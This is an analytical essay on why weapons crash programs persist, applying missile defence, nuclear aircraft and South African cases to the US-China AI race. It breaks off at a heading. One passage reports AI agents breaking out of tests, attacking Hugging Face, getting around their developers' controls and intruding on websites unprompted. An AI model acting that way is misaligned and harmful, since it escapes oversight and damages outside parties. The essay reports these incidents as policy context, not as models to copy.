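A state that cannot reassure its rival, or does not trust it, still has to decide whether to start a crash program. Suppose the rival has a 10 percent chance of getting a new weapon first, which would do the state 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units. If a crash program cuts the chance to 5 percent, the expected harm falls to 5 units, so the program is worth starting only if the haste adds less than 5 units of expected harm.

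That harm includes the money spent, the accidents that a slower program would have avoided, and any use of the weapon that would not have happened otherwise. The numbers are all invented, and in a real case nobody would know them precisely, but they are still useful for seeing which beliefs a decision depends on.

The 10 percent chance of losing is the product of two estimates, for example a 50 percent chance that the rival is racing at all and a 20 percent chance that it wins if it is. If better intelligence cuts the first estimate to 10 percent, the chance of losing falls to 2 percent and the gain from hurrying falls from 5 to 1. A program that was worth its risks at the beginning may no longer be, and its managers will find this out only if someone repeats the calculation.

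A state's crash program can also make its rival hurry. If news of the program raises the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 15 percent before the program halves it, the chance ends at 7.5 percent, only 2.5 percentage points lower than at the start. If the news raises it to 20 percent, halving it returns it to 10, and the state has paid for a crash program without reducing the rival's chance.

People who favour a crash program often reply that the loss would be far greater than 100. A larger loss strengthens their case if the harms of haste are ordinary ones, such as wasted money. But if haste lowers the chance of losing the race by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of an equally bad disaster by 5 points, the two effects cancel out, whether the loss is 100 or 100 million.

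## Why weapons programs continue after the threat is gone

Weapons programs often continue after the rival that prompted them gives up, collapses or turns out not to have been racing. Los Alamos kept working after November 1944, and Russia kept its military biological laboratories after the Soviet Union broke up. By then, other things help sustain the program, and some of them can create a new fear to replace the old one.

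### Missile defence and its changing enemies

*Budgetary and Technical Implications of the Administration's Plan for National Missile Defense* (Forden and Hall, 2000), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the purpose of the Strategic Defense Initiative changed every few years after it began in the 1980s. The first plan called for thousands of interceptors, on the ground and in space, to defend against a Soviet first strike. When the Soviet Union collapsed, planners reduced this to hundreds of interceptors to stop accidental or unauthorized launches. In 1993 the Clinton administration turned to research alone, because it expected enough warning of any new threat to build a defence in time. It later aimed to develop a system in three years and be ready to deploy it three years after that. By 2000 the plan was to stop a few dozen missiles from countries such as North Korea.

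The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-12* gives the budgets, in billions of dollars and without adjusting for inflation.

| Fiscal year | President asked for | Congress gave | Main purpose of the homeland defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | Stopping a Soviet first strike |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | Stopping accidental launches |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | Research |
| 1998 | 2.6 | 3.8 | Being ready to deploy within three years |
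| 2002 | 8.3 | 7.8 | Preparing to deploy against new missile powers |
| 2007 | 9.3 | 9.4 | Expanding the system first deployed in 2004 |

The end of the Soviet threat did reduce funding for US missile defense, which fell by 30 percent between 1990 and 1994. But Congress gave the program $2.6 billion more than President Clinton requested over fiscal years 1996 to 1998, and by 1998 funding had almost recovered. Congress voted the last of that money in 1997, so the revival began before the two 1998 events usually cited as its cause. Those events were North Korea's attempt to launch a satellite over Japan and a warning from a commission under Donald Rumsfeld that new missile threats might arrive with little notice.

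The totals also include defences against shorter-range missiles, which Iraq had fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Some of the extra money therefore went toward countering a real threat.

The larger rise in missile defence spending came after 2001. *BMD expenditures*, a review of the spending, attributes it to President George W. Bush, who left the treaty limiting missile defences and ordered a system to be deployed by the end of 2004 against future missiles from Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The United States had overthrown the Iraqi government by then, but it still went ahead with the deployment, with Iran and North Korea as the remaining enemies.

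In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against advanced weapons of the kind that Russia and China have. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like the one he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026), it could deal with a North Korean attack, but a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm it. (The Pentagon's own figure is $185 billion, for a different design.)

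Supporters of the missile defence program still wanted it each time the stated threat changed, so the particular threat can't fully explain their support. The change of enemy doesn't prove bad faith, since in 2017 North Korea did test missiles with the range to reach the United States.

### Organisations and districts: the nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered aircraft could in theory stay in the air for days, and the United States began studying the idea in 1946. An early study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that nuclear flight was possible but that newer technology would probably make it obsolete, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025). The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still set up a joint program in 1951. It soon provided work for General Electric, Convair, Lockheed, Pratt & Whitney,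 and government laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho.

Garthoff (2016), in *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, traces American intelligence reporting on a Soviet counterpart to the American nuclear-powered aircraft. In November 1957 the agencies reported "no positive evidence" of Soviet research on such an aircraft, but estimated that the Soviets were probably testing reactor parts for one. He counts eleven more estimates on the subject over the next four years, and in eight of them the Air Force dissented, arguing that the Soviets were further ahead. On the committee that assessed foreign atomic work, the most alarmed members came from the Air Force and the AEC, the two organisations paying for the American aircraft.

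They also had allies in Congress. In 1958 the National Security Council decided to cancel the program, but the Air Force, the AEC and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blocked the decision. According to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, the joint committee knew that the aircraft supporters were promising for 1963 would be slow and unfit for combat, but flying one before the Soviets did had great psychological appeal.

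On 1 December 1958, Aviation Week published an article headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber", with drawings and details of the engines. The aircraft was a real Soviet prototype that the Americans called the Bounder, but it had ordinary engines and did not fly until October 1959. President Eisenhower told reporters on 10 December 1958 that there was "absolutely no intelligence" behind the story, but Aviation Week still referred to "the Soviet feat" in its 22 December issue. The editor later argued that whether the bomber had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", since the United States was falling behind in any case.

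Aviation Week's *1958*, a look back at the episode, calls the report an elaborate hoax that helped extend the funding for a few years. The report may have helped less than that, since alarm over Sputnik also helped the program's supporters prevent its cancellation that year, and Eisenhower agreed to sharp cuts only six months after the report appeared.

### Secrecy

Eisenhower could deny the magazine's published story, but he could not release the top-secret estimates in which his agencies admitted having no evidence. He was similarly unable to explain his doubts about the missile gap. In mid-1959, after the story had been circulating for half a year, the AEC's chairman, John McCone, told the joint committee that he knew of nobody in the government with dependable information about the Soviet aircraft.

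Secrecy can also keep legislators from learning what a program is for, which makes it hard for them to argue that its purpose has gone. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that at a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Angus King complained that he could not find out what Golden Dome would protect or what it would cost, because the main details are classified.

But secrecy only partly explains the aircraft's survival. Air Force intelligence officers could read every secret estimate and still dissented. Garthoff thinks they were reluctant to accept that an absence of evidence was itself evidence.

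### The rival's response

The Americans flew a modified B-36 bomber carrying a working reactor, which did not power the plane, to test whether they could shield a crew from radiation. Soviet intelligence learned that a flight in late December 1955 had gone well and took it as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. According to a Russian account that Garthoff cites, this stimulated Soviet work on nuclear-powered aircraft, which had not been a priority until then. In 1957, American analysts guessed correctly, but without evidence, that a Soviet program existed.

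Critics of missile defence predict a similar reaction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, argues that American interceptors could push rivals to deploy more nuclear weapons to overwhelm them. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American defences. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, and Putin had nothing to lose by blaming the Americans. The aircraft example is better documented because the account of the Soviet reaction draws on Soviet records.

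### Money already spent

Suppose a weapons system costs 10 units, of which the government has spent 7. If the finished system would be worth 5, the government should spend the remaining 3, even though starting it was a mistake. If the threat then fades and the value drops to 2, the government should stop, regardless of the 7 already spent. In practice, stopping is harder because someone then has to answer for the wasted 7 units.

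In November 2026 the White House asked Congress to fund Golden Dome at a rate of $5 billion a year. It said production already under way could not otherwise continue, according to UA.News' *White House seeks additional agency funding from Congress*. The same is true of any unfinished program. This can be a good argument for funding if most of the money has already been spent, but it leaves out what the system would be worth.

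Past spending does not always keep a program going. When President Kennedy canceled the nuclear aircraft program, he cited the 15 years and roughly $1 billion already spent on it as a reason to give up.

### Scientific interest

Curiosity is hard to separate from the other motives, since a scientist who finds a problem fascinating usually also draws a salary for working on it. Rotblat heard it more often than any other reason for staying at Los Alamos. The best evidence of it from the aircraft programs is that American and Soviet engineers evidently found nuclear propulsion worth pursuing even without a bomber. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s the United States spent more than $3.9 billion, in 1996 prices, on nuclear engines for rockets and other unmanned craft, mainly for use in space. Soviet engineers reused their aircraft's old base near Semipalatinsk for similar research.

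Work of this kind can also frighten the other side. In 1962 American analysts stopped mentioning nuclear aircraft in their estimates and began to worry about Soviet beam weapons. Garthoff writes that this fear later led to far more expensive American research than the aircraft had. In 1992 investigators confirmed on site that the suspected Soviet beam-weapon centre had been working on a nuclear rocket for a mission to Mars.

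### Two programs that ended

Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft on 28 March 1961, about two months after taking office. He was impressed by the success of American long-range missiles, which could do the bomber's job. People in southeast Idaho sent their senator a great many telegrams, but this had no effect.

Kennedy had ended the American program while the Soviet one was still running. That summer the Soviets flew a bomber with a reactor aboard, as the Americans had done in 1955, and then they gave up too because shielding the crew was too difficult and missiles were better. Garthoff finds that American estimates of Soviet progress followed doubts about the American aircraft more closely than what was known about the Soviet one. In November 1961, the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a story that the Soviet Union had built a nuclear-powered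 bomber after all, based on the Bounder, but there is no sign that the plan was carried out.

South Africa began building nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Its white government feared encirclement by hostile black-led and communist states, and Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*, the program cost $250 million and produced six bombs in fifteen years. The government planned to reveal them privately to a power such as the United States if the situation became desperate.

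In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that 50,000 Cuban troops would withdraw and that Namibia, which South Africa then ruled, would become independent. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a review of the weapons. On 26 February 1990 he ordered the destruction of the six bombs and a partly built seventh, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. He told parliament about them only in March 1993.

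De Klerk said South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons because the threat was fading. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that he had never really accepted the case for the bombs, which were useless in border wars. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, thinks it more likely that de Klerk's government wanted to keep them from a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement. De Klerk had lifted the ban on the ANC just over three weeks before he ordered the dismantling, so the dates fit both explanations. If Babbage is right, South Africa's leaders replaced one fear with another, as supporters of American missile defence did, but their new fear was a reason to destroy the weapons.

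| | Missile defence after 1991 | Nuclear aircraft | South African bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Presidents and Congress, every year | A new president | A new president and a few ministers |
| Who stood to lose | An agency, its contractors and their supporters in Congress | The Air Force, the AEC, contractors, Idaho | The staff of a secret weapons plant |
| What leaders knew about the threat | The Soviet collapse was public, but future missile powers were uncertain | Almost nothing | Cuban troops were leaving under a signed agreement |
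| What they could use instead | Nuclear deterrence, but no other way to stop a missile in flight | Long-range missiles | Conventional forces |

Kennedy knew hardly more about the Soviet aircraft than Eisenhower had, so better intelligence did not end the aircraft program. It may have helped end South Africa's program, because the evidence there was unusually good. Anyone could watch the troops leave.

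Both men were new to office and had no record of defending the program. Clinton was also new in 1993, but he faced a Congress that could restore the funding, and he managed only to shrink missile defence for a few years. Secrecy made South Africa's program easier to end, because de Klerk's parliament did not know that the bombs existed and the people who had built them could hardly campaign in public to save their jobs.

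Programs are also easier to end when the people who lose them have an alternative. The Air Force lost an aircraft but already had its missiles. Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 while keeping a large nuclear arsenal, and Star Gate's few remaining users in 1995 had better sources of intelligence. Missile defence had no obvious substitute for people who did not trust deterrence.

### When it makes sense to continue

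Sometimes a government is right to keep a program after the threat has gone, because the threat may return faster than anyone can rebuild the program. Once teams break up and factories close, money alone can't restore them quickly. CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study of the missile defence budget, argues that the United States could not have deployed even a limited defence in 2004 without the research it had funded in the preceding decades.

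The strength of this argument depends on how long a defence takes to build and how much warning intelligence would give. If a defence takes ten years to build from nothing and intelligence would give five years' warning, the country could be exposed for five years. Research that cuts the building time to five years closes the gap, and the country need not deploy anything until the warning comes. Clinton's policy of being ready to deploy in three years followed this logic. The argument therefore often supports keeping a smaller program than the one the original threat produced.

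People with a stake in the decision will dispute how much warning there would be. Forden and Hall report that by 2000 the decision to rely on warning had become controversial, because the intelligence agencies had since shortened their estimate of the warning time. The decision looks better in hindsight, since North Korea did not test a missile that could reach the United States until 2017, nineteen years after its first satellite attempt. The shorter estimate led to a hurried plan to buy all 100 interceptors for the first stage before the first flight of the final round of testing, although the Pentagon's most recent interceptor had missed because of a faulty cooling system.

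The argument also depends on the weapon being useful if the threat came back. A nuclear-powered bomber would not have been useful, because missiles could do its job whether or not the Soviets had such a bomber.

South Africa gave up its bombs but kept a partial hedge. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that it still held about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, under international inspection. Each bomb had used 50 to 60 kilograms, so a later government would have had enough uranium for about six more, though the inspectors would probably have noticed.

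## What the United States and China believe about each other's AI programs

American officials have talked for years about racing China to build artificial intelligence, and since late 2024 some have wanted to run the effort like the U.S. atomic bomb project. The four questions from the earlier cases apply here too, but the last two, about when the truth came out and what happened to the program afterwards, can be only partly answered while the race continues.

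The fear is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and superintelligence, which would do it far better. Many people expect either to give the first country that has it a large military and economic advantage. The presumed program is therefore a Chinese state effort to build such systems first. A Chinese plan to put AI into factories and phones would be a commercial challenge, but a much weaker reason to hurry.

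### What Americans say China is building

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the work. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out soon afterwards that the commission's long report contained little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build it.

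Many Americans thought they had the evidence two months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and it came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

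Much of the alarm came from a cost estimate for V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people took this for the cost of the whole model, but DeepSeek had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the price of buying the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that month that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the falling price of AI.

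DeepSeek's R1 model was good evidence that a Chinese company was closer behind than many Americans had assumed. But DeepSeek was a private company that had grown out of a hedge fund, so R1 was poor evidence of a state program.

American companies drew different lessons from Chinese progress, which tended to suit their business interests. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell to China, argued for tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, wanted to sell China more chips. He told the Financial Times that November that China was going to win, then softened his claim, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". They may all have been sincere, but a politician who listened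 only to companies would have had trouble learning how far behind China was.

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could train AI models and use them to speed up experiments. The order mentioned a race for global technology dominance, but it did not set AGI as a goal or provide new money. Trump borrowed the commission's comparison but applied it to a rather different project, and "crash program" seems too strong a term for it.

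By late 2026 American officials sounded more confident. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that hackers were using them in cyberattacks, against which the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States was first and China second, "But whoever wins SI wins". (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI.)

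In January 2025 the fear that China was catching up was a reason to speed up AI development, and in November 2026 the belief that China was behind was a reason not to slow down. If officials want the same policy whether the rival is close or far behind, better intelligence about the gap will not change that policy much.

### What the Chinese say about the United States

In public, Chinese officials complain more about American limits on sales to China than about American AI development. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese authorities have also worried about losing secrets. The Wall Street Journal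 reported in March 2025 that they had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

Several people who build Chinese models think they are behind the United States. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening, despite the success of Chinese models that anyone can download. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. They had some reason to be modest, since a company that wants more chips gains little by claiming to do well without them. But unlike most American officials, they know Chinese laboratories from the inside.

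Chinese scholars tend to accept American warnings about AI but distrust the proposal to slow its development. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays urging caution on 30 November. At a later forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace of progress, not appeals from powerful people with interests of their own. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed with the Americans that AI systems had already begun to help improve themselves, but he preferred monitoring models to slowing development.

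sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that Gao Wen, who runs a large state laboratory and sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told the same forum that "development is the main thing". Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which would probably affect a program to build superintelligence first. An American hawk could still quote his remark about development as proof that China is racing.

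None of this shows what Xi Jinping and his advisers privately believe about the American program. But they can read that an American commission wanted a new Manhattan Project and that an American president has compared one of his programs to the original. If they assume the worst, they can find grounds for it in public sources.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI vary because people measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability score for each model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models directly against American ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, also publishes a combined index. For chips, one of the few official figures comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw American export controls when he testified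 to Congress in June 2025.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | China 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek's best model and the best American one on software and cyber tasks | The American model solved over 20 percent more tasks |
| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Best American model and best downloadable model, from China's Xiaomi | 58 points to 46, by Xiaomi's own account of its score |
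| Kessler, June 2025 | Huawei's capacity to make AI chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 |

The CAISI test covers one company's model and is more than a year old, and CAISI belongs to the department that restricts China's access to chips. The Artificial Analysis comparison is more recent, but it is between a closed model, which customers can use only through its maker, and an open one, which anyone can download. People often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese. That would be misleading if a Chinese company kept its best model private, or if an American company had a much better model that it had not released.

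Epoch's figure compares the two countries most directly, but it is easy to misread. A lag of seven months means that the best Chinese model matches what American models could do seven months earlier, not that China will draw level in seven months. The lag also depends on the speed of progress, so it can shrink even if China gains no ground. If the Chinese model is 8 points behind on an index that rises 14 points a year, the lag is about seven months. If progress doubled in speed and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to about three and a half months.

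Chinese models may also be close behind partly because they learn from American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, from which they could train their own. If China keeps up largely this way, American companies that speed up also help Chinese companies speed up, and a Chinese model a few months behind is weak evidence that China could take the lead.

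The gap appears bigger in chips than in model scores. A company can sometimes make up for scarce chips with clever engineering, as DeepSeek did, but the supply of chips also limits how many people can use a finished model and how many experiments its makers can run. Kessler warned Congress not to take too much comfort from his estimate, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

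### Whether China has a crash program

These measurements concern capability. They would look much the same whether several private companies were competing for customers or the government had ordered them all to build superintelligence.

There is some evidence that China intends to build AGI. In April 2023 the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or AI with many uses, and translators disagree about which the Politburo meant. Some Chinese companies have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Their American competitors have stated the same goals, and few people take those statements as proof of a secret US government program.

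The best-documented Chinese crash program is for making chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, sells such machines. People familiar with the work called it China's Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. Better chips would help China develop AGI if its leaders decided to pursue it, but China would also want them for phones, cars and weapons, particularly because the United States was trying to cut off its supply.

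The Chinese government's published plans for AI are mostly about putting it to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that aimed for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan set no target for AGI. A national AI investment fund set up that year had 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, while four American technology companies were spending about $400 billion a year on data centres and other capital projects. The fund is only part of China's state spending, but a government trying to win a race to superintelligence would probably have given it more.

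China's army has its own plans for AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the army wants to use it to make decisions faster than its enemies can. Faster decisions are a good reason for alarm about how a war over Taiwan might go, but they don't require AGI.

Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in late 2026, but Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" while China built up its own chip industry. A government in a desperate hurry would probably buy every good chip it could get. China seems to have accepted slower AI progress now to depend less on the United States later. But Chinese buyers may instead have expected Washington to cancel the licences, or have been getting enough chips by smuggling them and renting them abroad, so the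 low orders are only suggestive.

Chinese companies also keep publishing their models, often with detailed papers on how they trained them. In a secret crash program, the best researchers would probably stop publishing, and rival companies would have to share their chips. Nobody has reported either happening on a large scale, but a small secret laboratory could exist alongside the public ones without leaving much trace.

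The evidence suggests that China has a crash program for chips and a large, fairly ordinary industrial policy for AI, but not that the state is racing to build AGI, at least for now. Helberg could still prove right if China's leaders change their minds, and one of the likelier reasons they would is seeing the United States treat AGI as decisive.

### Decisions made because of a rival

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing a safety rule because of competition. Its earlier policy promised to pause development if it could not make a more powerful model safe enough. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

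The same fear can apply to domestic competitors, and Anthropic's closest ones at the time were American. Its belief about them was much better founded than most of the fears in this history, because OpenAI and Google were openly selling what they had built. Anthropic could be right about its rivals and still add to the danger, since each of them could use the same argument for not pausing.

When Trump met Xi in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

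Yet the same companies slowed down several times that year. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks independently, broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether after another agent got around its controls, and it shelved a model's public release, which it had planned for October.

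In each case the companies were responding to something their own systems had done. They had direct evidence of that danger, but could only estimate the danger from China. The pauses were also short compared with the lead. Epoch thinks Chinese models usually trail by seven months, and two weeks is about a fifteenth of that, so OpenAI could expect to be ahead of every Chinese company when it resumed. The episode shows that fear of a rival does not always prevent restraint. It does not show what a company would do if it needed to pause for six months, or if its nearest rival were a few days behind.

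### The dialogue

The two governments began discussing these risks in September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and he and Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

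The United States and China use different names for the AI dialogue they agreed to hold. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House's name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions only a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference could cause confusion, because a Chinese analyst who hears an American official say that China is in a race for "super intelligence" now has to guess whether he means a machine cleverer than any human or a better chatbot.

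The incident channel deals with a risk that did not exist for bombs or missiles, that a country will mistake an AI agent's unprompted action for a rival's deliberate attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone telling them to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington could assure Beijing that it was not under deliberate attack if American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure. A telephone line would help only if the Chinese believed the person on the other end. The investor Stephen Wu said it was still unclear what counted as an incident or who would answer.

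The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump was able to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump has rejected what he calls "globalist regulation".

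Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders left their disputes over chips unresolved.

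It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due by November, took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, states that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month and suggested the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. If they do, each government will learn something about how the other judges its own models, which would be better evidence than most of what either has now.

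## Whether the weapons precedents apply to AI

Researchers were warning about an AI race years before American officials began calling for a new Manhattan Project. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and talk of a race might do some of the same harm even if no race was under way.

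*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, applies the history of the atomic bomb and the missile gap to AI. According to the article, some crash programs are justified, and American scientists were right to want one in 1942 given how little they knew. But governments should vigorously gather intelligence on a rival's capabilities and intentions before they start another crash program.

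People who argue from these precedents usually also advise distrusting secrecy, because it kept the Army's and Navy's lower missile estimates from getting a fair hearing. They also advise scientists to use their influence early, while a government still needs them to start a program. Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project with a letter in 1939, but his 1945 petition went unheeded.

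### When it helps to know how close a rival is

One well-known model suggests that following the advice to gather intelligence could make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

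A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival team's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to two teams with e at 1 and µ at 2.

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 1 | 0 |
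| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33 percent |
| Both capabilities | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | 42 percent |

In the first row, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it already had a 50 percent chance of winning, and the cut adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in those cases, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 5 points. The two effects cancel out, so neither team cuts safety. In the second row, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. In the third, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead, or a rival that drops every precaution would overtake it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

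Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that in real research the more capable team does not always win. They added luck to the model and found that sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer than keeping it private, unless a small advantage in capability almost guarantees victory. They also point out that leading AI companies were publishing their results while still spending a good deal on safety, which the original model would not predict.

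The original model also leaves out the kind of mistake that caused the missile gap, because its teams may lack information but never hold false beliefs. Suppose the leader is 0.9 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. It would choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk, when it could have won with a 10 percent risk. Correct intelligence would greatly reduce the risk in this case, even on the model's own terms.

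More importantly, the model assumes that everyone is racing. In the summer of 1942, the most useful fact about Germany was that it had decided not to start a crash program, and information about relative capability would not have revealed that. The two pieces of advice are therefore compatible. Finding out whether a rival is racing is nearly always worthwhile, but if the rival is racing, learning that it is close behind may tempt the leader to take more risks.

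Something like this happened when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The news that a Chinese company was close behind was broadly accurate. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. People playing a game have much less to lose than a company or a government, so the result is only suggestive.

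### Five predictions

If AI follows the pattern of the weapons cases, five things should happen:

1. Estimates of the rival will run high where the evidence is thin.
2. Correction will come only after the main commitments.
3. The work will continue under a new justification.
4. Secrecy will shut out dissent.
5. One side's effort will create the other's.

#### High estimates

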